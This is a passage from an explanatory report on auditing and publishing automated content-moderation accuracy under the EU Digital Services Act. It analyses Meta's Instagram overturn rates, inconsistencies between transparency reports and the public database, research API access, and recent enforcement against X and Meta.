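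The file should cover the rest of the year in the same way, with the date of each change to the rule, the model or the thresholds. It should include the full record of the finding about the guideline, up to the retest results. The auditor could then sample removals made after the retrained classifier's release and check whether the error rate had fallen below 3%. If it had, the auditor could record that the platform exceeded its budget for part of the year, since the regulation requires the report to document non-compliance even when it lasted only for a limited period.

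## Publishing results that others can check

The invented platform's internal and outside auditors have seen its records, while users, journalists and researchers have only what it publishes. The DSA requires platforms to publish a lot, but a platform can probably comply without publishing an error rate that outsiders can test.

### What the DSA requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database lists individual decisions almost as they happen, while the reports give totals for a longer period.

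Until recently, platforms chose their own formats and categories. In November 2024, the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2024/2835, which introduced a common machine-readable template from July 2025. The largest platforms report twice a year, with figures for each content category, member state and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026. Their categories match those in the database, so they can be checked for consistency on a large scale (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

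Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) shows the new format. It consists of a spreadsheet and 11 data files, including one on appeals and one on automated tools. About a month later Snap replaced it with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) but kept the original available, so readers can see what changed.

### How Meta calculated Instagram's accuracy figure

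Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, the last period before the common template. Its indicator of accuracy is the automation overturn rate, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. This is the share of automated actions taken between 1 January and 30 June that Meta had reversed by the end of July. Meta therefore had seven months to reverse a removal made on 1 January but only one month for a removal made on 30 June. Because users have six months to complain, the figure leaves out some later reversals, though Meta expects these to be few.

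The report also gives a rate for Instagram posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The table shows some of these rates, with the number of reviewers Meta assigned to each language.

| Language | Automation overturn rate | Reviewers, Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| German | 7.1% | 635 |
| Maltese | 9.1% | 1 |
| Estonian | 16.8% | 3 |
| Dutch | 21.3% | 111 |
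| Danish | 22.1% | 23 |

The lowest rate among the 24 languages, for Spanish, is well above the overall 4.1%. An average can't be lower than every figure that goes into it, so the 4.1% must include actions that the language table leaves out. Some of these are on Facebook, and others may be spam with no recognisable language. On Instagram, the number of posts Meta restored after complaints was 3.9% of the number it removed, or 6.6% if spam is excluded. The report doesn't explain the difference, and readers who see only the 4.1% will underestimate how often Meta reverses automated decisions about ordinary posts.

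The language rates are also hard to interpret. Suppose 25% of removals in one language are wrong and users get 40% of those reversed, while in another language 12.5% are wrong and users get 80% reversed. Both languages would have an overturn rate of 10%, even though removals in the first are twice as likely to be wrong. Danish speakers may suffer more wrongful removals than Spanish speakers, or they may appeal more often.

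Meta had better evidence. In the same report, Meta says that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers, but it gives no results. Later in 2025, outside its DSA reporting, it published the sample-based precision figures for the third quarter, which imply that up to 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram were wrong. These figures suggest that the choice of method greatly affects the estimated error rate, though they don't prove that 4.1% was too low, because they are global and cover a different period.

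### What "accuracy" can mean

The DSA doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues identify three ways in which a platform could support its figure:

- It can count the decisions that users got reversed. This costs almost nothing, because the platform already has the records, but the figure improves whenever the platform grants fewer complaints.
- It can have people review a sample of its decisions again. This costs more, and the results are uncertain for small languages or rarely used rules, but appeals can then serve as a separate check.
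- It can describe its quality controls in words, which leaves outsiders nothing to test.

Meta's overturn rate counts reversals, so appeals can't test it.

The common template helps because it covers precision, recall and the method used to calculate them. But a platform could still count every removal it didn't reverse as correct. The invented platform would then report 95.3% precision for October, compared with 94% from its sample.

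The law also doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance. If the invented platform had published its 6% error rate without declaring the 3% budget, readers could call the result bad, but they couldn't show the platform had missed its own standard.

### The contents of a checkable report

Agarwal and colleagues list eight things a report needs before outsiders can check it. The table shows how the invented platform could supply them for October.

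| What the report states | Entry for October |
|---|---|
| Which decisions it covers | Public posts removed under version 4 of the harassment rule, in all languages and on all products, with reversals matched to October removals |
| Number of removals, and how many users could appeal | 1,000,000, of which 950,000 were open to appeal |
| Reversals and confirmed misses | 47,000 and 140,000 |
| Target, and when and how the platform set it | At most 3% wrongful in October itself, approved on 15 September without using appeal results |
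| Source of each accuracy figure | 94% precision, from expert review of 2,000 random removals |
| Share of reversals and confirmed misses that may not be real errors | At most 20% of each, by assumption; the finding fails only above 36.2% of reversals |
| When the test would be uninformative | If users could appeal too few removals for reversals to exceed the budget |
| Result | Finding: the platform missed its target |

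An outsider could check the result with simple arithmetic. Even if 20% of the reversals were not real errors, 37,600 wrongful removals would remain, more than the 30,000 allowed.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the new template already supplies most of the counts, and that a platform wouldn't have to disclose anything it doesn't already calculate. The second claim seems optimistic, because platforms may have no target and may not match reversals to the original removals. Meta's complaint tables don't match them, but Meta calculates its overturn rate by following a fixed set of actions, so it can evidently do the matching for automated decisions.

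They also record several objections, including that a company will choose an easy target if missing it could be embarrassing. They would therefore require the company to publish the target its managers actually use and explain any change. The most serious problem is probably that outsiders would have trouble confirming that the two targets were the same. Still, a public target of 10% would let users and regulators ask why the platform finds it acceptable for one removal in ten to be wrongful.

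Separate targets could also create a lot of work. A platform with 15 rules, 24 languages and three products would need 1,080, one for each combination. Agarwal and colleagues would require targets only where there are enough decisions for a useful test, and would have the platform publish the share of combinations that have one. That is sensible, but it would leave out many small languages, where moderation may be worst. Confirmed misses would still give an upper bound on recall in those languages.

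Regulators might also impose a bad method on everyone. Agarwal and colleagues would let platforms choose their methods, as long as they disclose them. A platform could also meet its target by changing which decisions count, for example by moving difficult posts to another category, so it should publish the target with a fixed definition of the decisions it covers.

### Three consistency tests on Instagram's reports

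Outsiders can still check whether a platform's published numbers agree with each other. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, did this for Instagram's first four DSA reports. They tested whether the totals in each report added up (internal consistency), whether the reports matched the public database and other DSA documents (external consistency), and whether the figures were comparable over time (historical consistency).

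The named categories didn't add up to the totals. In the first report, 71.4 million of 76.3 million removals, or 94%, came under no named rule. The total includes "other violations", so the gap isn't an arithmetic error, but readers can't tell what Instagram removed. The gap shrank to 1.4 million in the second report, which listed spam separately for the first time. For the fourth report, Sekwenz and colleagues give a gap of 147,746, but the figures in their table leave 92,702. The next report, for the first half of 2025, still has about 703,000 removals, or 5%, without a named rule.

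The comparison with the database produced larger discrepancies. The table shows how many Instagram accounts Meta terminated according to each source. It omits the first report because the database opened only in September 2023.

| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second (October 2023 to March 2024) | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third (April to September 2024) | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
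| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

Different definitions may explain some of this, since the reports refer to account "terminations" and the database to "restrictions". Sekwenz and colleagues also report that, according to Instagram's risk assessment, Meta generated some database entries afterwards from logs rather than directly from its moderation process. They add that its auditor, EY, found no fully standardised process for reconciling the two sources. Outsiders can't tell which source, if either, is right.

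The historical test needs more caution. Sekwenz and colleagues found that total removals fell by 51%, 67% and 44% from one report to the next, and that Meta did not explain the falls. Spam accounts for 98% of the second fall, so that fall may have a single cause rather than reflect a general decline in enforcement. The third fall may only reflect a shorter reporting period. The third report ends in September 2024 and the fifth begins in January 2025, so the fourth probably covers only three months. If so, monthly removals rose by about 11%.

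These tests can show that records are unreliable, but not how many removals were wrong. A platform with perfectly matching reports could still exceed its error budget. The study covers only one service, before the common template took effect. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's totals for late 2025 differed by a factor of more than 170, which shows that the template hasn't solved the problem.

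### Comparing the public database with platform data

Platforms write both the reports and the database entries, so matching figures could share the same omission. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a second check against the platform's own data, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the DSA.

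The checker would collect everything the platform had moderated during a given period. AI tools would sort the posts by type of violation, and the checker would use the results and the posts' metadata to reconstruct the statement of reasons that each decision should have produced. It would then compare the reconstructed statements with those in the database and send any differences to a person. This could reveal missing entries and misleading labels. For example, earlier research cited by Tessa and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the database.

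Tessa and colleagues haven't tested the method, and the AI tools could create a lot of extra work. Software removed 12.3 million Instagram posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. If the tools misclassified 5% of them, people would have more than 600,000 false discrepancies to examine. A better first step would be to check whether each removal has an entry, which needs no AI. People could then compare the reasons for a random sample.

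### Researchers' access to posts

Article 40(12) requires very large platforms to let researchers use publicly accessible data. Meta and TikTok do this mainly through research APIs, interfaces that let approved researchers search for posts. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of what users see is available through these APIs. They ran a test account on TikTok before the 2024 US election and another on Instagram before the 2025 German election, saved more than 4,000 recommended posts, and searched for them through the APIs.

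They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram figure reflects an old rule that limited access to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. In November 2025 Meta lowered the minimum to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the sample. Other gaps remain, such as Instagram Stories, which disappear before the interface can include them. The study also used only two accounts, both set up to follow political content, so its percentages aren't reliable for either platform as a whole.

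The more serious gap for a moderation audit is that the interfaces leave out posts that platforms have removed. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked the TikTok posts in their study in March 2025, 23% were no longer available, and they couldn't tell whether TikTok had removed those posts or users had deleted or hidden them. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that has disappeared from its interface, and Meta has a similar rule. Researchers could therefore use these tools to look for missed violations among the remaining posts, but not to estimate how many removals were wrong.

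### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission objected to the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, gaps in its public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access. The decision didn't concern the accuracy of X's moderation or its published error rates.

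In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems with advertising and researcher access. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out, so the deadline is in mid-January 2027. X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its jurisdiction. The Commission said it would defend the decision in court.

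Meta avoided a fine over its reporting and appeals procedures, which the European Commission had criticised in October 2025. On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that it had made Meta's promised changes legally binding. Meta has four months to introduce them. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. People who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files.

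Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the Commission told the news site netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case didn't mean Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. Other parts of the investigation remain open, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political posts. Repro Uncensored, which tracks account takedowns, wants Meta to explain who will examine the attached evidence and how much of that work software will do. The question is reasonable because an easier form won't help users if the same faulty system decides the appeal.

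Easier appeals could also make Meta's published accuracy look worse. Suppose the invented platform simplified its appeal form and reversals rose from 47,000 to 55,000, while wrongful removals stayed at 60,000. Its overturn rate would rise from 4.7% to 5.5%, even though its moderation was no worse and 8,000 more users had got their posts back.

On 2 December 2026, the European Commission met platforms and national regulators to discuss the reports and the database. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* lists data quality, category labels and inconsistencies between the two sources among the topics. Participants said they were willing to cooperate, but the Commission announced no new requirements or deadlines.

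### Privacy, evasion and the incentive to measure less

More detailed reports can expose individual users. If a table showed that the invented platform had removed two Maltese-language posts about self-harm in October, people in a small community might guess who wrote them. The platform could combine small categories or replace low counts with "fewer than 10". Removed posts need more protection, since republishing harassment would harm its target again. Approved researchers could study a random sample in a secure environment, with names hidden where possible. Deletion rules should protect users who withdraw their own posts, but they shouldn't prevent researchers from checking the platform's removals.

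Publishing some details would also help people evade moderation. The invented platform shouldn't publish the score below which no one reviews a post, or examples of disguised threats that its classifier misses. Error rates and sample sizes are much less useful to an abuser. Recall by language is a harder case, because a very low figure for one language would show where abuse is likely to stay up. But speakers of that language probably know already, and secrecy would make it easier for the platform to ignore the problem. The platform could delay publishing such a figure for a few months while it fixes the problem, provided that an outside auditor or regulator knows the figure and the deadline.

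The incentive to measure less is harder to remove. The invented platform found more errors by checking a sample than it would have found from appeals alone, so a competitor that checked no samples could look better without making fewer mistakes. A platform can also hide a problem by checking so few posts that the margin of error is too wide for anyone to show it missed its target.

The Commission could reduce this incentive by requiring every very large platform to publish its precision, measured on a random sample of a minimum size, alongside its overturn rate. If two people each review the same 2,000 removals at a minute per removal, the work takes about 67 hours. Repeating this for each of the 24 official languages would take about 1,600 hours every six months, plus experts' time for disputed cases, which is manageable for a company with thousands of reviewers.
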